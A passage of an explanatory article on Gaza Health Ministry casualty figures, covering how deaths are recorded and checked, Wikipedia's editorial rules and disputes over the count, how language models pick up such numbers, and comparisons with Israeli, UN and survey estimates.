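# Gaza Health Ministry casualty figures on Wikipedia and in the answers of language models

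## The ministry, Wikipedia's rules and the two ways a model gets a number

Careful answers to the question "How many people have died in Gaza?" differ in the date, area, kinds of death and source they use. Associated Press' *Palestinian death toll in Gaza tops 73,000, officials say* (2026) put the Gaza Health Ministry's running total of war deaths at 73,001 in June 2026, and News' *Israel kills 2 in Gaza, raising death toll from genocide to 73,786* (2026) reported 73,786 on 14 September. Neither number includes people in Gaza who died of hunger, disease or lost medical care, or the about 1,200 people who died in the Hamas-led attack on Israel of 7 October 2023, who are part of the war's toll but not Gaza's. Using a survey, Michael Spagat and colleagues estimated violent deaths alone at 75,200 by 5 January 2025, more than the ministry had counted twenty months later.

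Journalists, United Nations agencies and Wikipedia cite the ministry's count more than any other. Wikipedia's volunteer editors have argued since 2023 over whether to use the count, what other figures to put beside it and how to name the ministry. Their decisions may also affect what people who never open Wikipedia read, because the language models behind chatbots such as ChatGPT draw on text from the web, both during training and when they look things up.

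The total has kept rising even though a ceasefire has been in force since 10 October 2025. *Katil İsrail ateşkese rağmen Gazze'de son 24 saatte 4 kişiyi öldürdü*, a later report by the Turkish state broadcaster TRT Haber, gives the ministry's count as 74,699, which is 913 more than in September. Over the same period, the ministry's figure for people killed in Israeli attacks since the ceasefire rose by only 275, from 1,372 to 1,647. Most of the other 638 were presumably people who died earlier and whom the ministry added late, some of them after rescuers dug their bodies out of the rubble. Late additions like these can make a model's answer out of date even in a month when few people are killed.

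The wording around the number varies too. A News states as fact that the war is a genocide, and the Turkish headline calls Israel a murderer, while Associated Press reports a total from the same ministry without either term. Copying the number into an encyclopedia article or a language model's answer also means choosing whether to keep the wording around it.

### The ministry within Gaza's government

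The Gaza Health Ministry, officially the Palestinian Ministry of Health – Gaza, dates from 2007, when Hamas took over the Gaza Strip. Hamas is an Islamist movement that several Western countries list as a terrorist organisation. Its government then began to appoint its own health ministers, in parallel with those of the Palestinian Authority, which governs parts of the West Bank from Ramallah.

When Hamas took over the hospitals, Basem Naim, its first health minister, replaced directors and staff who had ties to Fatah with people who identified with Hamas. Fatah is the secular nationalist party that leads the Palestinian Authority. Doctors went on strike for about a month. Jomaa Alsaqqa, who had been a surgeon at al-Shifa Hospital for 20 years, lost his post over his support for Fatah and faced arrests and assaults. Naim denied any political motive and said he had dismissed managers for managerial,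 financial and moral corruption.

The break with Ramallah was never complete, however. The Palestinian Authority kept some power over the Gaza ministry, and it pays salaries there and supplies medical equipment. In 2023 officials described the staff as a mix of recent Hamas hires and older civil servants affiliated with Fatah. Ahmed al-Kahlot, who directed Kamal Adwan Hospital, said some of his colleagues leaned towards Fatah and some were independent. The Associated Press describes the ministry as part of the Hamas-led government and its staff as medical professionals.

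The Palestinian Authority's health ministry in Ramallah also publishes the Gaza figures, after confirming them with its own staff in the Strip. This gives the figures some added credibility, since the Authority is Hamas's political rival and has no obvious reason to cover for it. But the Ramallah ministry confirms the same records rather than making a second count, so an editor who distrusted the Gaza ministry in October 2023 had no other official source for Palestinian casualties in the territory.

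It is therefore accurate to call the ministry "Hamas-run", and also accurate to mention its civil servants and the salaries from Ramallah. The reliability of its count has to be judged by how it records deaths and what outsiders found when they checked the records, because neither of those facts is enough to establish it.

### The rules that editors argue from

Wikipedia has no editor-in-chief. Editors who disagree appeal to written policies, and the arguments over the ministry turn on only a few of them.

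Articles must rest on *reliable sources*, meaning publications with a reputation for fact-checking and accuracy. An editor may take the figure of 73,001 from the Associated Press, for example, but not from an anonymous social media post. Bias alone does not rule a source out, but editors are supposed to balance a slanted source with others. They also judge sources subject by subject. On the English Wikipedia, they have classed the Anti-Defamation League (ADL), an American organisation that campaigns against antisemitism, as unreliable on the Israeli–Palestinian conflict.

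The policy on a *neutral point of view* requires editors to represent all significant views in reliable sources fairly, proportionately and, as far as possible, without bias. An article may report that Israeli officials dispute a figure and that United Nations agencies use it, but it may not state that one of them is lying. The policy also covers word choice. "The ministry claimed" hints at doubt, so the policy recommends a plainer verb such as "said". In principle, editors cannot override the policy by consensus.

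Under Wikipedia's *due weight* rule, an article gives each view space in proportion to its prominence in reliable sources, regardless of its popularity among editors or the public. If nearly all serious reporting gives the ministry's total and a lone commentator offers a far lower one, the article should not present the two as equals. But if reputable sources of about equal standing contradict each other, it should describe both. Most disputes about "balance" are over which of these two situations applies.

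A Wikipedia article can attribute a casualty figure or state it in Wikipedia's own voice, which editors call "wikivoice". With *attribution*, the sentence gives its source: "According to the Gaza Health Ministry, the war has killed 73,001 people in the territory." In wikivoice, it reads "The war has killed 73,001 people in Gaza", with at most a footnote. The neutrality policy forbids stating a seriously contested claim as fact. It also forbids presenting an uncontested fact as somebody's opinion, since needless attribution makes readers think there is a dispute. An editor who wants the ministry's name in the sentence and an editor who wants it out can therefore cite the same policy. They disagree about whether the count is seriously contested, and by whom.

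In June 2024 the English Wikipedia had two articles about the same Israeli operation in Nuseirat, in central Gaza. One described a rescue of hostages and followed the official Israeli account, while the other described a massacre and relied on the ministry's numbers. Editors fought over both until administrators restricted access to them. Wikipedia forbids separate articles for each side of a dispute about one event. In January 2025, after further discussion, editors merged the two under the title "Nuseirat rescue and massacre".

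### How a dispute ends

When editors can't settle a dispute by talking, one of them can open a *request for comment*, a formal discussion of a single question, such as "Should articles call the ministry Hamas-run?" Editors state a position and argue for it. They call these positions "!votes", meaning "not votes" (programmers use "!" for "not"), as a reminder that the count alone is not supposed to decide the matter. An experienced editor who took no part, the *closer*, then reads the discussion and rules on what the consensus is.

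Jewish Journal's *Wikipedia Editors Place a Near Total Ban on Calling Gaza Health Ministry* (2024) explains that the closer weighs how many editors took each side and how well their arguments fit site policy. In principle, a minority with the better policy argument can win. The 2024 discussion of "Hamas-run" went against the phrase in most contexts. The closer noted a majority of about three to one and found no policy reason to decide against the majority.

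It is less clear how often that happens when the vote is lopsided. An editor who had wanted the phrase conceded to Jewish Journal that such a result would be hard to overturn, and another longtime editor called Wikipedia "a numbers game" in which most participants arrive with their minds made up. Both were on the losing side, and the article quotes few people from the winning side, so their comments are weak evidence about the quality of the debate. Their comments do explain why so many of the disputes over this topic are about who gets to take part.

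A ruling of this kind also applies only to the language edition whose editors made it. The Hebrew, Arabic and German Wikipedias each have their own editors and habits. In 2021, for instance, Hebrew Wikipedia's editors changed "occupation" to "rule" in the title of their article on the West Bank.

### Who may edit

On the English Wikipedia, only accounts that are at least 30 days old and have made at least 500 edits can currently edit articles about the conflict, so a reader who signs up today cannot directly correct a death toll. Editors who qualify may undo another person's change only once a day across the whole topic.

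These limits come from the Arbitration Committee, a panel of elected volunteers that rules on editors' conduct but not on the content of articles. In 2008 it drew up its first special rules for the conflict. The 500-edit threshold has applied to the topic since at least 2019, although the news agency JTA presented it as new in the committee's ruling of January 2025. The change in 2025 was that administrators now lock the relevant articles by default, without waiting for disruption.

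The same ruling introduced a new "balanced editing restriction". An editor under this restriction may make no more than a third of their edits in any 30-day period to pages on the conflict, counting articles, drafts and their discussion pages, according to *Palestine-Israel articles 5 has closed* (Bri, 2025), a report in Wikipedia's newspaper, *The Signpost*. JTA noted that administrators can impose it on editors who devote a disproportionate share of their work to the conflict, even if they have broken no conduct rule. The committee also banned eight editors from the topic. Press accounts labelled six of them pro-Palestine and two pro-Israel, but the stated grounds were their behaviour, not their views.

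The regime is still in force and has, if anything, grown. A 2026 statement on Wikipedia's arbitration requests page, *Arbitration/Requests/Clarification and Amendment*, treats the conflict between Iran and Israel, including that year's war, as part of the same restricted area. The committee also still bans individual editors. JNS's *Wikipedia indefinitely bans anti-Israel user from editing pages about Palestinian conflict* describes one such ban, on an editor with more than 18,700 edits. An edit count that high shows a limit of the entry rule, which keeps out newcomers and throwaway accounts but not a committed partisan with years of practice.

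A ban also leaves the editor's existing text in place and does not trigger a review of it. Stub's *Biased Wikipedia edits on Israel, Oct. 7 remain on site*, in the *Times of Israel*, summarises a 2026 report in which the ADL examined 382 edits by one editor whom Wikipedia had since expelled and found 346 of them intact across six articles. The ADL reads this as bias left uncorrected, but other editors may have kept the edits because they were sound, and the ADL is itself a party to these disputes.

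### The training route and the search route

Information on Wikipedia can reach a language model in two ways. In the *training route*, the model answers from what it learned from the text its developer trained it on. That text ends at a date called the model's cutoff. A model with a cutoff in June 2026 could at best have learned a total of about 73,000.

A model using the *search route* fetches pages when someone asks a question and writes its answer from them. Its figure can be as recent as the pages it finds, but it can also reproduce their omissions and errors.

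Stub reports the ADL's claim that biased Wikipedia pages spread by both routes, entering AI training pipelines and search results, and so influence what millions of people read. The ADL is a campaign group, and its claim is about Wikipedia's coverage of the conflict in general. Stub's examples from the articles on Hamas and the Gaza war concern how they treat Hamas and the 7 October attack, not the number of dead in Gaza.

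## What the ministry's figure counts and how it has been checked

The total a model gives began as entries in the ministry's records, most of them made in hospitals. BBC's *Gaza health ministry denies manipulating death toll figures* (2025) describes how Alam Hirzallah registered three deaths at al-Shifa Hospital in Gaza City in April 2025. His cousin's wife Asma and her children Mayar, 5, and Abdullah, 3, had died after Israeli shells hit their house, and the family had brought the bodies in on an electric rickshaw. Staff asked for their full names and their identity numbers in the Palestinian population registry, which Israel administers. They then gave him a paper confirming the deaths and told him to come back for the certificates.

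### How a death enters the count

Hospitals and their morgues use an electronic patient system called e-Hospital. *The Truth About Gaza's Death Toll* (Sidhwa, 2026) explains that a person with a war injury gets code 7 if they leave hospital alive and code 63 if they die. Field hospitals run by charities or foreign governments don't use e-Hospital, so they send the ministry a spreadsheet. Feroze Sidhwa, a doctor who volunteered in Gaza, defends the count in his article as well as describing it.

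Many bodies never reach a hospital. Since January 2024 relatives have been able to report a death through an online form, which also asks whether a hospital received the body. Zaher al-Wahidi, the ministry's head of statistics, has said that these reports go to a judicial committee. The person who reported the death has to appear with two witnesses who are not close relatives, and a judge hears each of them separately. Prosecutors investigate the date, place and circumstances to establish whether the person died and whether the war was the cause.

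When a family reports a death, a hospital may already have counted the body as unidentified. In that case the ministry is supposed to add the name and subtract one from its tally of unidentified dead, which leaves the total unchanged. The total should rise only if no hospital had counted the person. Of the people whose deaths families reported in July 2024, 55% had passed through a hospital as unidentified bodies, 22% had been buried by families who did not go to a hospital, and 23% were missing or presumed to be under rubble.

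### Breakdown and recovery in 2024

The system depended on a central database at al-Shifa, with a backup at al-Rantissi hospital. Israeli raids on hospitals in Gaza City in November 2023 destroyed data centres and cut the connection to the civil registry. ReliefWeb's *Inside Gaza's graveyard*, a 2024 article from the research charity Action on Armed Violence, describes how hospitals recorded deaths after that. Hospitals in the south could no longer look up names and numbers, so staff typed them in by hand and made mistakes. Hospitals in the north used pen and paper. When that became impossible, hospital spokespeople counted the bodies, and staff tagged and photographed them in the hope of identifying them later.

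By March 2024, 81% of the deaths the ministry was adding had no name attached. On 31 March, 15,070 of the 32,845 deaths it had counted, or 46%, were unidentified. WHYY's *Why the U.N. revised the numbers of women and children killed* reported that the United Nations lowered its figures for women and children that May, while keeping the total, because the ministry could break down only the identified deaths by age and sex.

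Hospitals in the north had begun to get their computers back in February, and by August all the major functioning hospitals could again send records to the central database. The online form also helped, and 6,187 deaths had been confirmed through it by 6 August. On that date, 7,200 of 39,677 deaths (18%) were unidentified. *Assessing the Gaza Death Toll After Eighteen Months of War* (Epstein, 2025) reports that the number of unidentified deaths reached zero in December 2024. Gabriel Epstein wrote this study, the most detailed critical examination of the ministry's lists, for the Washington Institute for Near East Policy, an American think tank.

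The resulting list was much better. On 23 March 2025 the ministry released 50,021 names, matching the total it claimed for the first time. Of these entries, 99.95% had a name, age, sex, date of birth and valid identity number. Hospitals and morgues had supplied 38,952 of the entries, and relatives had supplied 11,069.

### Why names disappeared from the list

That list set off the sharpest dispute about the ministry's honesty. Euronews (2025) reported that about 3,400 people named on the August and October 2024 lists were missing from it, including at least 1,000 children, and that the ministry had not announced the removals. HonestReporting, a pro-Israel media watchdog, said this strongly indicated "deliberate manipulation, not honest error".

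Epstein's comparison of the lists shows two clean-ups. Between August and October 2024 the ministry removed 1,772 entries, three-quarters of which had come from hospitals and morgues. Al-Wahidi said the removals followed an audit that began when living people complained that they were on the list of the dead. Friends or neighbours had sometimes registered a body without knowing the identity number or the full name, which includes the father's and grandfather's names, and the record was attached to the wrong person.

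Between October 2024 and March 2025 the ministry removed another 1,896 entries, almost 90% of which came from relatives' reports. The committee had found that some of the people had died of natural causes, some were in Israeli prisons, and some were missing with no good reason to think they were dead. Al-Wahidi told the BBC that removal was a precaution and that names might return after checks. By March 2025 the ministry had put back 241 of the nearly 4,000 entries removed since June 2024.

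The removals also showed that al-Wahidi was wrong when he said in August 2024 that the ministry meant to count only deaths confirmed by medics or a judicial process. In April 2025 the ministry admitted that until October 2024 it had added relatives' reports without review by the committee. Epstein calls this a serious failing, even allowing for the war, because false entries remained for months, hidden by the larger number of new deaths.

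It is harder to find a motive in the pattern, because removing the names raised the share of adult men only slightly. Their inclusion had therefore done little to exaggerate the share of women and children. Michael Spagat, whose survey estimate opened the previous section, told the BBC that he saw "a big clean-up operation" and no attempt to mislead. He also admitted that he should have treated the earlier lists as more provisional.

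### What the count leaves out

The ministry treats deaths from hunger or lost medical care as indirect and aims to keep them off its main list. However, relatives had no separate form for indirect deaths until 29 April 2025, and Epstein thinks it likely that some had entered the list by then. Most indirect deaths are still not on it, which is one reason why Paul Spiegel, a public health researcher at Johns Hopkins University, considered the ministry's total an underestimate in 2024.

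The ministry's count also leaves out most bodies under rubble. In August 2024 BBC's *More than 40,000 killed in Gaza, Hamas-run health ministry says* cited local officials' estimate of about 10,000, and by January 2025 the authorities' figure was above 11,000. Neither estimate should simply be added to the ministry's total, because the families' form has always had an option for people buried under rubble, so some of them may already be on the list. The estimates also come from the Government Media Office, a separate arm of the Hamas government with no system for counting the dead. Epstein found that in March 2025 this office reported 17,954 children killed, against 15,613 on the ministry's list of the same date, and 12,365 women, against 9,790. News reports have often attributed the office's figures to the ministry, so a number "from Gaza officials" may not be the ministry's count.

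The ministry does not separate civilians from combatants, saying that its staff are not equipped to make such legal and military judgements. Its list gives some indirect evidence about the split, since men aged 18 to 45 were 2.84 times as likely to die as women of those ages. Civilian men also tend to die in wars at higher rates than civilian women, but Epstein reasonably takes a gap this wide to mean that the count includes many combatants.

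Some fighters are also missing from the ministry's list. L'Orient Today, a Lebanese news site, checked the July 2025 list and could not find Yahya Sinwar, the former Hamas leader, or Mohammed Deif, the former commander of its armed wing. The Israeli army had confirmed both deaths. Epstein argues that many fighters die in tunnels or remote places and that Hamas presses families not to acknowledge their deaths. He expects a moderate undercount made up largely of combatants, whereas survey and statistical estimates put the number of uncounted violent deaths higher.

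### Why the total rises during a ceasefire

Late additions can far outnumber new deaths. The ministry registered 1,664 deaths during the truce, between 19 January and 18 March 2025, and broke them down by type. Only 176 were new deaths, and another 29 were people who died of earlier injuries. Rescuers had recovered 887 bodies, and 572 entries came from the judicial committee, which released its decisions in batches.

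Since the ceasefire of October 2025, new attacks have added more deaths to the ministry's total than recovered bodies have. Shurafa and Magdy (2026), in *Palestinian death toll in Gaza tops 73,000 as Israel launches strikes*, reported that nearly 1,000 people had died in attacks since the ceasefire began by June 2026, when the total stood at 73,001. The latest total, for 5 December 2026, is 74,812, according to *Gaza death toll surges to 74,812 since onset of Israeli aggression* (2026) from WAFA, the Palestinian Authority's news agency. An Arabic report from Wattan the same day, *ارتفاع حصيلة الشهداء إلى 74,812 والإصابات إلى 176,423 منذ بدء العدوان* (2026), put deaths in attacks since the ceasefire at 1,739 and recovered bodies at 859.

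The total therefore rose by 1,811 in less than six months, about 1,060 more than the count of deaths in new attacks did. Even if rescuers had found all 859 bodies since June, about 200 additions would remain, most of which presumably resulted from committee decisions. Over a few days, the two counts can rise by the same amount. Europa Press' *Aumentan a más de 74.800 los muertos por la ofensiva de Israel* gave 74,808 deaths on 2 December, including 1,735 since the ceasefire, so both counts rose by four in the next three days.

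Lists of names appear much less often than totals. Tech for Palestine, a project that republishes the lists in English, has one with 60,199 names, obtained through the monitoring group Iraq Body Count. This list added 1,826 people to the July 2025 list of 58,380 and removed seven. Sidhwa, writing in February 2026, dated the newest list to 4 August 2025. That date would fit the list of 60,199, but his breakdown adds up to 68,225, so he may have put an old date on a more recent release. The last list whose date and size match is therefore from the summer of 2025, and about 14,600 deaths in the current total came after it.

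### Comparisons with other records

After earlier wars, the United Nations investigated deaths in Gaza itself, and its totals came out slightly below the ministry's each time.

| War | Ministry | United Nations | Difference, as a share of the UN figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2008–09 | 1,440 | 1,385 | 4.0% |
| 2014 | 2,310 | 2,251 | 2.6% |
| 2021 | 260 | 256 | 1.6% |

The Gaza Health Ministry's death toll for the 2014 war differed from the Israeli Foreign Ministry's by 8.0%. After those wars, Israel disagreed with other observers mainly about how many of the dead were civilians.

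This good record makes wholesale invention by the same institution less likely. But those wars were far smaller, and the hospitals kept working through them. The comparisons can't show how well the ministry counted in March 2024, when it could not name the victims in nearly half of the deaths it reported. They are also weak evidence of how accurate its first tolls for single incidents are, such as the disputed toll for the explosion at al-Ahli hospital in October 2023.

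Two letters in the medical journal *The Lancet* tested the figures from the first weeks of the current war. *No evidence of inflated mortality reporting from the Gaza Ministry of Health* (2023), by Benjamin Huynh, Elizabeth Chin and Paul Spiegel, compared the ministry's figures with deaths among staff of UNRWA, the United Nations agency for Palestinian refugees, which records those deaths independently of the ministry. By 10 November 2023, UNRWA had lost 7.8 of every 1,000 staff, while the ministry's total came to 5.3 of every 1,000 people in Gaza. If the ministry had been heavily inflating its total, its rate should have been higher than UNRWA's. Deaths in both records also rose at similar times.

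UNRWA's staff are working adults, while Gaza's population includes a great many children, so the two death rates could differ even if both records were perfect. Zeina Jamaluddine and colleagues at the London School of Hygiene & Tropical Medicine partly addressed this weakness in the comparison in the other letter by looking only at people aged 20 to 59. They found that the ministry's death rate for that age group was broadly similar to the rates for UNRWA staff and for health workers.

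They also examined the records behind the total of 7,028 deaths from 7 to 26 October and found one duplicate identity number and one implausible age. Their most searching test compared the ages of the dead with their identity numbers. Palestinians normally get these numbers in order of birth, but an older system was not sequential, and officials twice held catch-up registrations after interruptions. The ages and numbers of the dead matched these irregularities. The researchers considered it implausible that somebody inventing people would have known the registry's history and reproduced it.

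Both letters cover a period when the hospital system was still largely intact, so they support the early count far better than the count of the following spring. There is at least one check for later periods, by Sidhwa, who was at Nasser hospital when Israel resumed heavy bombing on 18 March 2025. The ministry's factsheet attributed 22% of that day's 436 deaths to Nasser, or about 96. Sidhwa went through every electronic patient record for the day and found 92 people who had arrived dead or died in the emergency department. He supports the count and checked only one hospital on one day, but he worked from individual records.

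### The critics' case

The best-known statistical objection comes from Abraham Wyner, a statistician at the University of Pennsylvania. In a March 2024 article for *Tablet*, he looked at about two weeks of daily totals from late October and early November 2023. The running total rose in an almost perfectly straight line, and the daily numbers stayed close to their average. Because bombing is uneven, Wyner expected far more deaths on some days than on others. He also expected the deaths of women and of children to rise and fall together, since they die in the same buildings, but found that they did not. He concluded that the numbers were not real.

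The straight line is the weakest part of this argument, because adding up daily numbers hides most of their variation. If 200 people died one day and 340 the next, alternating for two weeks, the higher daily count would be 70% above the lower one. Yet the running total would never be more than 70 deaths away from a straight line that ends at 3,780. Almost any series of daily deaths without a trend would look straight on such a graph.

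The daily numbers Wyner analysed record when the ministry registered deaths, which is often later than when people died. A hospital with more bodies than it can process will report a fairly steady number each day and carry the rest over, and women and children killed in one building may enter the figures on different days. In February 2025 the ministry released a dashboard that sorts deaths by the month in which they happened, and Epstein found that it put more deaths in the first three months of the war than the daily reports had. This is consistent with backlogs, though it doesn't prove that they smoothed the particular days Wyner studied. It does show that the daily totals were a poor record of daily deaths, and Wyner's argument depends on their being a good one.

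A second objection concerns translations of the ministry's reports that gave "reliable media sources" as the source for thousands of unidentified deaths. Critics took this to mean that the ministry had been counting deaths from news stories. Al-Wahidi replied in August 2024 that the correct translation was "reliable sources", meaning hospital spokespeople and media staff who had helped to count bodies, and that the ministry never used press reports. His reply does not fully answer the objection, because the ministry itself had said in February 2024 that it relied partly on estimates from media reports for the north of Gaza. Sidhwa, who defends the count, writes that it temporarily included deaths reported by the Government Media Office.

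Epstein found a more serious problem in the same tally of unidentified deaths. When the ministry revised its hospital or family figures in 2024, the unidentified tally moved by exactly the same amount in the opposite direction, so the total stayed the same. On 1 April, for instance, the ministry added 2,864 family reports and removed 2,864 unidentified deaths. Under its own rule, a family report should have cancelled an unidentified entry only if the body had passed through a hospital, which was true of little more than half of the family reports in July. Epstein concludes that the tally worked, intentionally or not, as a "slush" category that concealed large revisions.

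Epstein is right that the ministry should have explained the practice, but the practice did not necessarily inflate the total. If a family's report is true but the person was never in the unidentified tally, subtracting a body from that tally makes the total too low. If the report is false, a wrong name replaces a real body and the total does not change. The reverse adjustments are more suspicious. Between 5 and 7 April the ministry withdrew 419 family reports, cut the hospital figure by 30 and raised the unidentified tally by 449. It may only have been restoring bodies that it had subtracted earlier because of the same reports, but it has never said so. Epstein does not think that the deaths were invented, and concludes that the March 2025 list largely reflects real ones.

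The third objection is that 2,295 of the 22,919 people on the list in April 2024, or 10%, had invalid identity numbers. Palestinian identity numbers contain a check digit calculated from the other eight, so a single mistyped digit makes the number fail the check. Among nine-digit numbers beginning with 8046, 83.8% failed, compared with 0.5% of all other nine-digit numbers. Many of the 8046 numbers also ran in sequence. Epstein infers that hospitals had used them as placeholders for bodies that arrived without papers, a practice the ministry has never acknowledged.

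Hospitals cut off from the registry would be expected to use placeholders like these, and by March 2025 only 24 invalid numbers were left. A valid number doesn't prove that its owner is dead, and outsiders can't check because the registry is not public. Israel, however, keeps its own copy, and as of April 2025 it had not officially challenged any name on the list. In January 2026, though, its army denied having accepted the total, according to The New Arab's *Israel denies accepting Gaza health ministry death toll* (2026).

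The critics have been proved partly right about natural deaths, since the ministry has removed such cases from its list and may not have found them all. But before the war Gaza averaged about 4,900 deaths a year from all causes, which would make roughly 7,100 over the period of the March 2025 list. Even if the ministry had wrongly included every one of them, some 43,000 of the list's 50,021 names would still be war deaths. The number wrongly included must be far lower than 7,100, because most natural deaths are among old people and only 3,839 people on the list were 60 or over, many of whom will have died in the attacks.

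## Israeli, United Nations and independent figures

Israel has a copy of Gaza's population registry and intelligence on who died there, so it could in principle publish its own death count. It had not done so by January 2026, according to The American Israelite's *IDF official says 71,000 killed in Gaza war* (the IDF is the Israeli army). It maintained only that it had killed roughly two to three civilians for every militant. Most Israeli figures in news reports are claims about combatants killed. The ministry does not separate combatants from civilians, so these claims cannot confirm or refute its total.

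### Israeli claims about combatants

In May 2024 Israel's prime minister, Benjamin Netanyahu, told a podcast that about 14,000 combatants and probably around 16,000 civilians had died. This total of 30,000 was about 5,000 lower than the ministry's count at the time. Czopek (2024) reported in *The UN adjusted its Gaza fatality reporting*, a fact-check for the American site PolitiFact, that the army did not answer a request for the data behind these numbers. By January 2026 the Israeli estimate had risen to about 25,000 Hamas fighters, according to All Israel News' *Gaza death toll*. With a total of about 70,000 deaths, the ratio would be 1.8 civilians per combatant, slightly below Israel's own range.

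The ages and sexes of the dead make a figure of 25,000 Hamas fighters hard to believe, though not impossible. Men aged 18 to 64 account for about 45% of direct deaths, both in the ministry's records and in the independent survey described below. That is about 31,500 of 70,000 people, and about four in five of those men would have to have been Hamas fighters for the figure to be right. In October 2024 the charity Action on Armed Violence made a much lower estimate. It assumed that equal numbers of civilian men and women had died and counted the surplus men as combatants, which gave 10,595 combatants among the 40,717 people on the ministry's list, or 26%. Civilian men die at a higher rate than civilian women, so this method should overstate the number of fighters on the list, but it cannot detect fighters whose deaths the ministry never recorded.

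Part of the difference may come from how the army counts. An Israeli intelligence source told the *Guardian* and the Israeli outlets +972 Magazine and Local Call that the army's public figures rested mainly on officers' own accounts, which probably overcounted dead fighters. In one case a battalion in Rafah recorded about 100 dead Palestinians as militants, and an officer who had served there later said that two of them had been armed. ACLED, which tracks armed conflicts, found that army reports with specifics such as a time, place or operation accounted for only about 8,500 dead militants by October 2024.

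### The leaked database

In August 2025 the same three outlets reported on a classified Israeli military intelligence database. As of May 2025 it listed 8,900 named fighters as dead or probably dead. The ministry's count at the time was about 53,000, so the named fighters amounted to 17% of it. Treating everyone else in the count as a civilian gives the widely repeated figure of 83% civilian deaths.

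This calculation assumes that Israeli intelligence had identified by name every fighter the army killed. The database covered only Hamas and Palestinian Islamic Jihad, a smaller armed group, so the calculation counts fighters from other factions as civilians. It also counts members of those two groups as civilians if the army killed them without identifying them. The 8,900 names and the ministry's total of 53,000 come from different lists, and nobody has shown how many of the 8,900 are included in the 53,000, though some well-known fighters are not.

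These gaps could raise or lower the result. If twice as many fighters died as are named in the database, the civilian share would fall to 66%. Using the ministry's total, 83% is close to the highest civilian share that the database allows, because any unnamed fighters among the dead would lower it. If the true toll was 50% higher than the ministry's count and all the uncounted dead were civilians, the share would rise to 89%. The army said that the numbers in the article were incorrect and that militant deaths might have been undercounted, but it released neither alternative figures nor a detailed method.

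### The January 2026 briefing

Israel came closest to giving a total on 29 January 2026, when senior military officials briefed Israeli reporters anonymously. One told the news site Ynet that "around 70,000 Gazans were killed during the war", not counting the missing, as Al-Monitor (2026) reported. The ministry's count was then 71,667. The official said the army was still working out how many of the dead were combatants. Israel's public broadcaster attributed the figure to COGAT, the Israeli body that coordinates government activities in the Palestinian territories, according to ABC57's *Israeli military reportedly acknowledges 70,000 killed in Gaza*. Military sources told the newspaper *Haaretz* that the number covered only deaths from direct military attacks. It left out people under the rubble and those who had died of hunger, cold or disease.

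By that evening the army had told the news agency JTA that the published details "do not reflect official IDF data" and that it would release any such information through official channels. In that statement the army did not call 70,000 wrong or offer another number.

News outlets described the episode differently. Ara's *The Israeli army now admits Hamas's death toll of more than 71,000* (2026) treated it as an admission, and All Israel News wrote that the army "confirms" the number. ABC57, which carried CNN's report, wrote that the military "reportedly acknowledges" it. Only ABC57's wording fits an anonymous briefing that the army disowned within hours.

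It is also doubtful whether the 70,000 came from a second count. Ara wrote that the army had accepted the ministry's estimate as a reference, and All Israel News wrote that the army was analysing the ministry's data. If these reports are right, the briefing adds no new measurement, but it shows that some Israeli officials found the total credible, which is some evidence for it given Israel's access to the registry.

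### What the United Nations counts for itself

Most United Nations figures depend on the ministry's, though they often look like an independent check. The UN Office for the Coordination of Humanitarian Affairs (OCHA) publishes regular summaries that relay the ministry's total, so an article that gives both numbers is citing one source twice. Farhan Haq, a deputy spokesman for the UN secretary-general, told Czopek that in this war, unlike earlier ones, the UN had no means of verifying the ministry's data first-hand.

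The UN human rights office verifies deaths individually, so its figures cover only those it has confirmed. Its best-known finding, from November 2024, is that about 70% of the Palestinians killed in residential buildings or similar housing were women and children. That percentage, which Wikipedia editors have also argued over, applies only to deaths in housing. Strikes on homes tend to kill families together, and men are more likely than women or children to die in combat, so the share is probably lower elsewhere. In the ministry's records up to January 2025, women, children and people over 64 together made up 54.0% of the dead.

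A third UN body, the gender equality agency UN Women (2026), corrects the ministry's count upwards. It concluded that official counts miss roughly 35–42% of deaths and based its own estimates on that correction. The correction comes from the kinds of academic study described below, and UN Women did not gather new data on the dead.

### The May 2024 revision

On 6 May 2024 the UN reported 34,735 deaths in Gaza, including more than 9,500 women and more than 14,500 children. Two days later it reported 34,844 deaths, but listed only 4,959 women and 7,797 children.

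The UN's earlier breakdown came from the Government Media Office, whose numbers the UN had used while the ministry could not supply a breakdown. The new one came from the ministry and covered fewer people, only the 24,686 dead whom the ministry had fully identified by 30 April. About 10,000 others were still included in the total but not in the breakdown by women, children, men and elderly people.

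The total had risen by 109, but many commentators took the smaller numbers for a retraction. The American television host Joe Scarborough wrote that the UN had halved its estimates of women and children killed and that the Hamas figures were apparently false. Israel Katz, then Israel's foreign minister, wrote of "the miraculous resurrection of the dead in Gaza". An Instagram post claimed that the UN had admitted inflating the casualty numbers by nearly half.

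The critics were right that the old breakdown was unreliable, and the size of its error can be measured by comparing both breakdowns for the 34,535 deaths that the ministry had reported by 30 April 2024. *Mortality risk for healthcare workers and journalists in the Gaza Strip* estimates from the ministry's data that 23,595 of the dead were adults, which leaves about 10,900 children, compared with about 15,000 in the Government Media Office's figures. With adult women added, the ministry's data give about 19,900 women and children, and the media office's figures give about 24,800.

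The like-for-like reduction was about a fifth, and the share of women and children among the dead fell from 72% to 58%. The UN's summary gave 52%, partly because it put elderly women in a separate category. This substantially corrects a percentage that governments and newspapers had been quoting for months, but it gives no reason to lower the total number of deaths.

### Capture–recapture

Zeina Jamaluddine and colleagues used *capture–recapture* to estimate how many direct deaths the ministry missed. This method uses the overlap between incomplete lists of deaths to estimate how many deaths are on none of them.

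Suppose a hospital list has 60 names, a list of obituaries has 50, and 30 names are on both. The obituaries include half of the people on the hospital list. If they also include half of everyone who died, 100 people have died. The two lists together name 80 different people (60 + 50 − 30), so 20 deaths are on neither. In general, the estimate is the product of the two lists' lengths divided by the overlap. With only 20 shared names, it would be 60 × 50 ÷ 20 = 150, and 60 deaths would be on neither list. Arab News' *Gaza war death toll could be 40 percent higher, says study* explained to general readers that less overlap suggests more deaths have gone unrecorded.

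The weak step is inferring "half of everyone who died" from "half of the hospital list". This inference holds only if being on one list makes a person neither more nor less likely to be on the other. If families who got a body to hospital were also more likely to post an obituary, the overlap would be too large and the estimate too low. If families skipped the ministry's online form because a hospital had already registered the death, the overlap would be too small and the estimate too high. Spelling differences can also reduce the overlap, because researchers may count one person listed under two versions of a name as two people. *Deaths, injuries and detentions during civil demonstrations in Sudan*, which used the same technique, gives accurate matching and independent lists as its main requirements. A third list helps when the lists are not independent, because researchers can then fit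 models in which two of them depend on each other.

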